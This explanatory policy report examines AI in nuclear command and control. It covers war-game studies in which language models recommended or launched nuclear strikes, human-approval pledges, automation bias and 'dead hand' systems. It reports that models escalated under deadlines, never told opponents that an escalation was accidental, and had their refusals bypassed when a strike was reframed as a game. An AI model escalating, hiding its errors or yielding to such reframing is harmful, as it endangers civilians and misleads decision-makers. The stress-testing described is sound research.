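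The researchers asked the models every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often, so more consistent models were not always more cautious.

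Changing which country the models advised affected their answers more than adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

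Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single move in a game presented as an academic exercise. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching always won. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English, but an added instruction to reason in English raised this to 93%. Five of the models launched in most runs regardless of language.

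Touchent presented the question as a game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. Such refusals are a weak safeguard, since a user can get around them by describing the decision differently.

Most of these models are no longer the latest. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes the most recent test, an informal one on a personal website that includes newer Claude models. In one scenario, the model could save 1,000 civilians only by striking a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the strike in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, and in none of 12 when it played China against the United States. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same sensitivity to nationality. The samples are small, but at least one newer model is evidently still sensitive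 to details of the scenario.

### Why these figures are not error rates

Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results could hardly be further apart.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis, with no winner | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A game without a deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
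| Touchent | One move, with certain victory and no retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a game contains many moves and Payne's count includes some threats. None of them shows how often a model would recommend nuclear use in real crises, because that also depends on how often each kind of situation arises. Suppose a model recommended nuclear use in 1% of ordinary crises and in every crisis with a deadline. Its overall rate would be about 2% if one crisis in a hundred had a deadline, and about 50% if half of them did. Researchers can measure what the model does in each situation, but nobody knows how often each situation would arise.

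Measuring an error rate also requires knowing the correct answers. Jensen and colleagues did not specify correct answers, because experts disagree about them, and had no human answers for comparison. In Touchent's game, launching was the winning move, so a model that declined to launch was playing badly under the rules, even though most people would prefer its advice.

In Payne's games, each model predicted what its opponent would do, so its predictions can be checked against the opponent's actual moves. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. Between 6% and 11% of predictions were at least 200 points too low, an error as large as expecting a conventional assault and getting a nuclear threat. Strategic Command is interested in tools that predict an opponent's reaction, but the opponents here were other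 language models, so the figures do not measure how well a model would predict a human leader.

These experiments are good at measuring a model's tendencies under stated conditions, how much those tendencies change with the wording, and how much they vary between identical runs. A model's restraint under one set of conditions may be a poor guide to its behaviour under another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' experiments, but its successor launched in 97% of Touchent's English runs when its side was losing.

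### Do the instructions explain the escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. They also treated threats to destroy cities as much weaker moves until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave a player another reason to use one. So it is not very surprising that the models escalated and never conceded anything. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives matter more than the model's character, though they accept that they did too few runs to settle this.

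Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than how to back down or accept defeat. Because deterrence depends on being believed, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private.

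Both explanations are probably partly right. Touchent's results in Japanese suggest that a model's training texts matter, because the strategic situation was the same in every language. But when his models were instructed to win and launching guaranteed a win, most of them launched regardless of language. Payne responds to the charge that he primed the models by noting that they behaved very differently from one another when given the same background. This shows that his set-up did not fully determine the results, but it does not show that the models would escalate as much under other rules.

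The objection is also less reassuring than it appears, because Rivera and colleagues expect that military users would give a model goals and background too. A real warning comes with a deadline, and a staff officer might well ask for the option most likely to make the enemy back down. If such a request can make a cautious model aggressive, the staff would need to know that before relying on its advice.

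### Human players use nuclear weapons too

People may also be readier to use nuclear weapons in a game than in reality, because nobody dies and because, as League and Dawson write, war games give players a strong bias towards action. When Payne calls his models' nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, he is comparing players in a game with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

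A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same game, but the game with 214 experts did not include nuclear options. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum use an experimental war game called SIGNAL to study how different kinds of nuclear weapon affect the threshold for nuclear use. Games like SIGNAL could provide a human baseline. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use, but that work predates modern language models.

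There is no good evidence that language models are more willing to use nuclear weapons than people playing the same game. But nobody proposes to choose a president's advisers by how they play war games, so even if the models were only as willing as people, that would be little reason to trust them in that role.

### Advice to the people who decide

The most obvious objection is that no government plans to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use. Payne agrees in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026): "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He adds that models already advise human strategists and will probably do so more.

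A model that summarises intelligence or drafts options can change how likely an attack seems and how dangerous it seems to wait, and so whether an alarm appears to justify a launch. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. How far people would correct a model's bad advice depends partly on automation bias.

Payne found at least one accidental escalation in 18 of the 21 games. The program notified the model responsible that the action was unintended and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. The opponents, who saw only the action, treated it as deliberate. An adviser that behaved this way would be dangerous if a false alarm like the one in June 1980 led to precautions that the other side noticed.

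In another of his scenarios, the briefing described credible intelligence that the opponent was preparing a massive first strike. In one game, Claude wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another, Gemini accepted the warning and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. Claude's caution resembled that of the officers who dismissed the historical false alarms. But the models had no sensor data to check, so the game tested how they responded to a warning, not whether they could tell true warnings from false ones.

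These studies strengthen the case against relying on a language model's judgement about what to do next, but add little to the case against using a small network to sort infrared flashes. Engineers can at least count a missile classifier's false alarms, whereas experts disagree on the right answers to most of the questions in these simulations. A new objective, deadline or language can also change a model's advice so much that a military would have to retest an advisory tool whenever its instructions changed.

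## Whether human approval makes up for unreliable AI

Human approval prevents harm from an AI system's bad advice only if the person can tell that the advice is wrong and rejects it. Nuclear-armed states rely on this safeguard when they promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ in what a person has to control.

### What states have promised

The three Western nuclear powers made a joint pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Biden and President Xi issued a much shorter statement in November 2024. Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. The table gives the key words of these and other statements. Most are from the Arms Control Association's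 fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and India's October statement is from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| Statement | Key words | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes |
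| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever the use of AI | Unclear |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 | The use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use takes "positive human actions" | No |
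| China, November 2025 | People must "take the ultimate responsibility", and relevant weapons must be under human control | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 (unofficial machine translation) | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
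| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | No |

France repeated its 2022 commitment in 2026. Pakistan supports the principle of human control over nuclear use and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise.

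The most important difference is whether the promise includes "informing" the decision. If a president launched because of a false AI-written report, the president would still have made the decision, so the launch would be consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed. It might not be consistent with the 2022 paper, which also requires human involvement in preparing critical information. However, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the 2022 paper does not mention AI. He also notes that a draft of an American declaration on military AI used almost the same wording, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

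Section 1638 is weaker than a ban. Its heading uses Congress's term for an expression of opinion, and although one paragraph states national policy, the operative words are "should not". The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate Senate bill would forbid. As of mid-November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

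None of these statements defines control or specifies how much time the person must have, what evidence the person must see besides the AI's output, or whether agreeing to a recommendation counts as making a decision. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions of how states may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Russia has opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear meaning in international law. The objection is reasonable, but Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is just as vague.

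Other governments would also find it hard to check whether a state was keeping its promise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, it is unclear whether the United States and China have taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement.

Most other countries want a broader commitment. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to adopt the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), according to the United Nations. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of the decision to use the weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

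*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. Their votes do not show that they want machines to decide. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution in committee, but they also opposed a more general one on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared the general resolution could lead to centralised global control of the technology. The United States may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution.

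The disagreement continued in December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

### How much does approval reduce errors?

Suppose an AI system recommends actions and a person has to approve each one. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and a is the chance that the person accepts a wrong one, then

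rate of wrong actions = e × a.

Suppose an AI system makes one wrong recommendation in every 1,000. If its operators have time to check its recommendations and they accept only 10% of the wrong ones, they will take one wrong action per 10,000 recommendations. If time pressure leads them to accept 70% of the wrong ones, they will take seven. Human approval then stops only 30% of the errors instead of 90%, so the risk is seven times as high even though the AI is no less reliable.

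Suppose a government will tolerate a wrong action in no more than one recommendation in a million. If people approve 10% of the AI's wrong recommendations, the AI may be wrong once in 100,000 recommendations, and by the rule of three it would take about 300,000 tests without an error to show that it met this limit. If they approve 70%, it may be wrong only once in 700,000, which would take about 2.1 million tests. Human approval therefore lowers the reliability the AI needs, but the government would still have to prove that the AI is very reliable.

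The operators could instead make up for the AI's unreliability, but only if they caught nearly all of its errors. If the AI was wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, they could accept no more than one in 1,000 of those wrong recommendations. To demonstrate this, testers would have to give them about 3,000 wrong recommendations under realistic pressure and see them reject every one.

An average acceptance rate can also be misleading. If one recommendation in 20 arrived under severe time pressure, the average in the example would be

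0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 13%.

A military that measured 13% over a year of routine work might feel reassured, but the relevant figure in a nuclear crisis would be 70%.

More approvers help if they have different evidence. Three people who each independently accept 10% of errors would all accept a given error only 0.1% of the time. If they all read only the same AI-written summary, they would probably make the same mistake, and the chance of all three accepting an error would stay close to 10%.

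*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) recommends this kind of calculation for the whole nuclear chain, using the event trees that regulators use to assess nuclear power stations. In its example, an AI system invents data about a threat. One branch of the tree gives the chance that other systems will correct the data, and another gives the chance that operators will check the original sensor readings. Both safeguards must fail before the false threat leads to a recommendation to strike. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods are worse at estimating the risks from human behaviour and organisations, so *a* may be the hardest number in the calculation to estimate.

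The formula also covers only one kind of error. It leaves out real attacks that the AI system fails to report, when the operator has no recommendation to approve or reject. It also leaves out correct warnings that the operator rejects. An operator who rejected every warning would reduce a to zero, but would be useless in an attack.

### Experiments on accepting a machine's mistakes

No published study appears to have measured how often nuclear warning crews accept bad advice. In the closest experiments, volunteers performed simulated military or aviation tasks, and many accepted bad advice.

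*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people decided whether targets in a simulated drone operation were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its opinion carried no information about the target. Participants reversed more than half of the judgements the robot disagreed with in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and about two thirds in an online version with 423. The images were deliberately ambiguous, which gave participants a reason to accept help, but a real crew would also want help most when the evidence was unclear.

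How much people know about AI seems to affect how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might do better, but an officer who has had a short course on a new system may well be in the group that knows a little.

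A more reliable machine can also make people worse at catching its errors. In a 2007 study by Ericka Rovira and colleagues, 18 people matched weapons to targets in a command simulation, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The aid's wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy more when it was right 80% of the time. The sample was small, but the effect makes sense because people learn from experience how much checking is worthwhile.

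An AI system's error rate and the share of its errors that operators accept are not independent. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and operators respond by accepting 50% of the errors instead of 10%. The tenfold reduction in AI errors would then only halve the rate of wrong actions, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Operators would also get very little practice at catching errors. At one recommendation a day, they would see a wrong one about every three years with the original system and about every 27 years with the improved one.

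Relying on a computer aid can make people miss events they would otherwise notice. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, and gave half of the students a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users missed it about 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

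Professionals make such mistakes too, not just students with little at stake in a simulator. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, nearly all the airline pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, even though their other instruments showed no fire.

Real crews have sometimes done much better. American officers rejected every false alarm of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov rejected another in 1983, but the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a wrong classification. The American officers had independent sensor data and a few minutes to compare it, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not. This suggests that *a* depends heavily on the time and evidence people have, so a government could reduce it by giving operators more of both. It also means that a low value of *a* at one command post may not apply to another.

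### What AI can change before anyone approves

A person can only approve what reaches them. If software reduces 1,000 infrared detections to the ten most suspicious, an officer may examine those ten carefully but will never see the other 990.

An AI that ranks options influences the decision less obviously, because every option remains available. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a documented tendency for leaders to fix on the first ideas they hear in a crisis, and notes that some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first few days. Officials had time to drop those proposals, but a president with six minutes might consider only the first option on the list. The AI that ranked the options would then have a large influence on the decision.

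A summary can mislead without containing any false statements. In 1983 Petrov had to decide before ground radars could have detected the reported missiles. In such a case, a language model might accurately write that the radars showed nothing, but omit that it was too early for them to detect anything. A leader would then wrongly take the blank screens as evidence against an attack, and would still sincerely believe that a human had made the decision.

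Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is most worried about influences from outside the nuclear system. Intelligence agencies and conventional forces will use AI to sort images and write assessments, and some of their work will reach people who advise on nuclear use, who may not know that AI was involved. He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI (systems, such as language models, that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options. This would be hard to do if an analyst had built on an earlier report without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

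Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Six months later, the head of Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, helping it analyse large streams of data (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). The remark does not necessarily contradict Shanahan, since the command does much besides running NC3, but it describes the kind of indirect influence he had in mind.

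Even the promises that cover human involvement in "informing" a decision may not help much. A staff officer who reads an AI-written summary and forwards it without checking it has still been involved.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Many specialists regard human approval as necessary but not sufficient. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, calls the requirement "woefully insufficient" in the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Saltini and Pan think it gives an illusion of safety unless a state can also show that the chance of an accidental launch is below some numerical limit. They consider the failure rate of the whole decision chain much more important than whether the chain includes a person.

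The best reply comes from the AI Frontiers essay, which argues that political leaders would neither give a machine the most important decision of their lives nor follow its advice against their own judgement. Elected leaders would face public outrage if they tried, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. On this view, Biden and Xi easily agreed to keep humans in control because neither would have considered doing otherwise.

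This argument is persuasive about leaders knowingly handing over the decision, but the essay overstates the legal barriers when it treats section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement as prohibitions. A leader might also want to hand over the decision in advance because a threat to retaliate is more believable if the leader cannot back down. In 2025 Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, which suggested that automated launch systems can make nuclear threats more credible. Vanity and public opinion are therefore not the only considerations, though the experiments do not show that any government plans to build such a system.

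The reply is much less convincing about advice. A confident leader may well refuse to act against their own judgement, but an AI-written assessment can help form that judgement. This can happen without the leader deferring to a machine, or even knowing that one was involved. The essay's author accepts a good deal of this, warning that AI could mislead people about an opponent and that new weapons could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The principle probably holds as a rule about who gives the order, but it is an unreliable way to catch errors.

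### Would people still have to decide if AI were reliable?

One reason to want a person in control is that the person might catch a mistake. A separate reason is that a decision to kill perhaps millions of people should belong to someone who has the political authority to make it and bears responsibility for it. Britain's promise of "human political control" and China's reference to "ultimate responsibility" both fit the second reason better.

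The first reason depends on evidence, and it could stop being true if AI improved. If a system misjudged attacks far less often than people did, and people were wrong more often than right when they overruled it, requiring their approval would make the outcome worse.

Shanahan argues that machines cannot replicate human common sense, contextual understanding and moral judgement, and that the decision to launch must remain a human responsibility, but he does not quite separate these claims. The first is a prediction and may turn out to be wrong. The second does not depend on it, because citizens give their president authority over nuclear weapons for reasons other than skill at interpreting infrared data.

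The argument from authority would therefore still largely apply to nuclear use. Testers can in principle measure how often a system is wrong about whether an attack is happening, because that is a question of fact. But the decision to destroy a city in response depends on what a country is willing to do, and to whom, so it has no correct answer of that kind. Before engineers could call an AI's launch decisions reliable, someone would have to specify which launches were right, and that person would be making the political decision.

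One objection to the argument from authority is that a leader could make the decision in advance. A president might order a system to retaliate if, say, 50 nuclear explosions destroyed the capital and the main command posts. A person with authority would have chosen the rule and would be responsible for it, so the argument does not obviously rule this out. But the leader would lose the chance to reconsider if, for example, the explosions came from an unexpected country or the enemy offered to surrender. Setting a rule in advance therefore gives a leader less control than deciding at the time, especially in situations nobody foresaw.

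If reliable AI could prevent mistaken launches that a human leader would order, insisting on the leader's freedom to choose might lead to millions of deaths. However, a state could let software delay an order or flag it as a possible mistake, without ever letting it order a launch. Even then, a mistaken delay or flag could stop a retaliation that the leader had every right to order. Holding a leader responsible may also mean little after a nuclear war, when there may be no court or electorate left to do it. It still has some value beforehand, because a leader who expects to be held responsible has a reason to demand good evidence.

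The argument that someone with political authority should approve each decision is much weaker in missile defence. A government can decide openly that its forces should shoot down incoming warheads, which leaves no important political question when software matches an interceptor to a track. Judging whether a flash came from a rocket or a cloud doesn't require an elected official either. For these functions, the case for human approval depends almost entirely on whether people catch more errors than they cause.

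A president who approves a nuclear launch after seeing only one AI-written account of the attack has legal authority and will bear the responsibility, but has had little real choice. Such a launch could still meet the letter of every pledge to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Political control requires that the leader can find out what the sensors detected and has time to refuse, even if the AI is usually right.

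## The case for relying on AI sooner

A leader can refuse bad advice only if there is time to examine it, and some strategists and Pentagon officials think leaders will have less and less time to do so. They argue that waiting for proof that AI is reliable may be more dangerous than using it now. They cite the speed of modern missiles, the mistakes people make, and the risk that an attack could kill a country's leaders before they order retaliation.

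### Can people still decide in time?

The argument from speed has five steps.

1. New missiles leave less time between detection and impact than older ones did.
2. People need some minimum time to judge a warning, choose a response and send an order.
3. Warning times are falling below that minimum, or soon will.
4. Machines can do the same work much faster.
5. So machines must take over some of it.

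In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile could arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes, so radar may not detect them until very late.

In the earlier example of a twenty-minute warning, the other steps took 14 minutes and left the president six to decide. If AI halved the time for those steps, the president would have 13 minutes. If a missile arrived in six minutes, however, the faster steps would still take seven, leaving the president no time to decide. Speeding up these steps is therefore most useful when the warning is long enough for a person to decide. To launch before the fastest missiles landed, a country would need a much faster system that did not wait for the president.

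O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the third premise. Russia's Avangard glider is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. They would not know exactly where the gliders would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. Submarines have been able to threaten Washington with cruise missiles for decades. Strategic Command's headquarters is in Nebraska, too far inland for Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, to reach.

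O'Brien is mostly right about intercontinental attacks. However, a glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect it later and have less time to confirm a satellite's warning. His answer on cruise missiles is weaker, because they can be a serious threat even though they are not new.

Shrinking warning times would not by themselves justify letting a machine order a nuclear launch, because a government can decide not to respond until after the missiles land. Lowther and McGiffin themselves list this as an option, combined with mobile missiles that are harder to destroy in a first strike. They object that it means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership. But launching early would not prevent those deaths, so they are a reason to deter or intercept an attack rather than to respond sooner.

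Missile defence is different because an interceptor must reach the missile before it lands. This need for speed is a good reason to automate, and armed forces accepted it long ago when they gave Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot automatic modes. But those modes follow written rules. Speed justifies machine learning only where written rules can't do the job, which may be true of telling warheads from decoys.

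### What commanders want AI to do

The officers who run American nuclear forces mostly ask for AI that would give them faster support. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said he would like to bring a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He wanted AI to process intelligence, track the state of his forces and use terabytes of data that would otherwise go to waste. Planning that now takes hours cannot be part of the response to a missile already in flight, so speeding it up would help in slower crises.

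Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs, plan upgrades and identify trends in cybersecurity. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, said speed was probably the most critical benefit. He imagined AI choosing the fastest and most secure route for a launch order when an enemy might have compromised some routes.

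Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and someone has to check them. But he said that no human operator could work out which route was safest, and an operator who cannot do that cannot check the AI's choice either. A mistake by the AI would pose little danger if the command centre kept sending every order by several routes at once, as it does now, and used AI only to add or rearrange routes. If AI picked a single route, one mistake could stop the order from arriving.

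None of these officers proposed letting AI decide on nuclear use. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear policy for the Air Force staff, said that the president would always make that decision. Hays rates most of the uses they asked for as low or medium risk. The officers were describing hopes rather than test results, but a modest trial would be enough to find out whether a maintenance scheduler works as they hope.

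### How to compare people with machines

People or older programs already do nearly all the jobs that AI might take over, and they make mistakes. Supporters of AI therefore argue that it should be compared with tired, frightened officers and ageing software rather than with perfection. If AI would do less harm than they do, each year of delay allows harm that could have been avoided.

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread good data, and the crew of the *Gettysburg* fired on their own side's aircraft. O'Brien, who opposes automating nuclear decisions, gives an example of human failure in intelligence work. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During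 the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the photographs implied, so software that connected them in time would have been extremely valuable.

It is right to judge AI against the system it would replace. A government that rejected a system because it failed once in 10,000 years, and kept one that failed once in 100 years, would be making its citizens less safe. The best argument against relying on AI sooner is that nobody has shown that it does better at the most dangerous tasks, and a comparison can easily seem to show this when it does not.

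A fair comparison has to test people and machines on the same cases. Suppose one alarm in ten is hard to judge, and an AI system misjudges 0.1% of the easy alarms and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall error rate of about 1.1%. Suppose also that older software dismisses the easy alarms, so officers see only the hard ones and misjudge 5% of them. The officers' error rate would be more than four times the AI's overall rate, even though they misjudge hard alarms half as often.

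A comparison of officers and AI also has to count false alarms and missed attacks separately. Suppose officers miss 5% of simulated attacks and mistake 0.1% of harmless events for attacks, while the AI misses 1% of attacks and mistakes 0.5% of harmless events. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, the AI makes less than a third as many errors. But in peacetime, when almost every event is harmless, it would raise five times as many false alarms as the officers. Which is better depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does.

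Finally, a military that keeps people in charge will be using neither the AI nor the officer alone, so it should measure how they perform together. The earlier formula, e × a, covers only the AI's errors that an officer accepts. If r is the chance that the officer rejects a correct answer, then for a yes-or-no judgement,

joint error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × r.

Suppose officers working without the AI are wrong in 3% of cases and the AI alone is wrong in 1%. If the officers review the AI's answers, catching half of its errors but overruling 1% of its correct answers, the final decision is wrong in about 1.5% of cases. That is better than the officers alone but worse than the AI alone. If they overrule only 0.1% of its correct answers, the error rate falls to about 0.6%, which is better than either alone.

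The comparison should also include new conventional software. The faulty chip of June 1980 is a reason to replace old equipment and check messages for errors, and neither requires machine learning. An average error rate also doesn't show the risk of using the same learned system at every command post, where an input that causes an error at one post will cause it at all of them at once.

O'Brien thought in 2019 that people were used to ambiguous data and that there was no sign a computer would handle it better. AI has since become much better at interpreting unclear text and images, so his claim needs testing again. Testers could compare people and AI quite well for missile defence, using recordings of aircraft and missiles whose identity is now known, but for nuclear warning they could compare them only on false alarms.

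### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The argument from deterrence concerns what happens if there is nobody left to decide.

1. A country is less likely to attack if it is sure that the other side will retaliate.
2. An attack that killed the leaders or cut their communications might prevent retaliation.
3. An automatic system would retaliate anyway.
4. So having such a system makes an attack less likely.

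The Soviet Union built something close to this. The fullest public account of Perimeter is in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems. According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership considered a completely automatic system and rejected it. Perimeter kept a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could order a launch only under three conditions:

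- The leadership had activated the system in a crisis.
- The bunker had lost contact with the leadership.
- Sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, from signs such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.

The officers would then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew across the country, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Lowther and McGiffin, citing Hoffman, likewise say the system became "ultrafast and automated" only after the leadership gave the order. They date it to the late 1980s, but Hoffman writes that the Soviet Union tested it in November 1984 and put it on duty in early 1985.

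Much of this is based on the recollections of a few former officers. It is unclear how much freedom the crew had to refuse, or whether the system also had a mode that bypassed them. Little is known about the current system. Viktor Yesin, a former commander in Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but there is no good public evidence that the improvements include machine learning.

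Perimeter also fits the first premise badly, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a system cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know it exists. Yarynich saw a different benefit, which was that Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter would not have to launch on an uncertain warning. They could expect retaliation even if they waited and were killed.

The rule for acting on an alarm supports him. If launching on a false alarm would be nine times as bad as failing to launch in a real attack, a leader should launch when the chance of an attack is above 90%. If a system like Perimeter made failing to launch only a tenth as bad as before, the chance would have to be above about 98.9%. Perimeter also required explosions on the ground, so sunlight reflected from clouds could not have met its conditions.

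### A "dead hand" for the United States?

Lowther and McGiffin suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described this as giving AI control over the launch button.

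They presented the idea as one of four options and wrote that they mainly wanted shrinking decision times to be taken seriously. They conceded that AI has failed many times. They also pointed out that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but no system can learn nuclear war that way.

The most important safety difference between their proposal and Perimeter is that the American system, as they explain, would choose a response from its own assessment of the incoming threat, so it could launch before anything had exploded. It would lack Perimeter's best protection against false alarms. The proposal is a response to the speed of missiles, and it would make launch on warning automatic, whereas Perimeter, if Yarynich was right, made it less necessary.

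O'Brien argues that any such system would have to rely on incomplete and false data, unlike a program playing Go, where both players can see every piece on the board. Before a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the networks that connect them. A system designed to treat missing data as a sign of attack might launch because of a broken link, while one designed to tolerate missing data might be no more certain to respond than the people it replaced.

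O'Brien also denies that only a machine could retaliate if the country's leaders were killed. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea, and they could carry a letter of last resort. British prime ministers write such letters by hand, telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. He also suggests more mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

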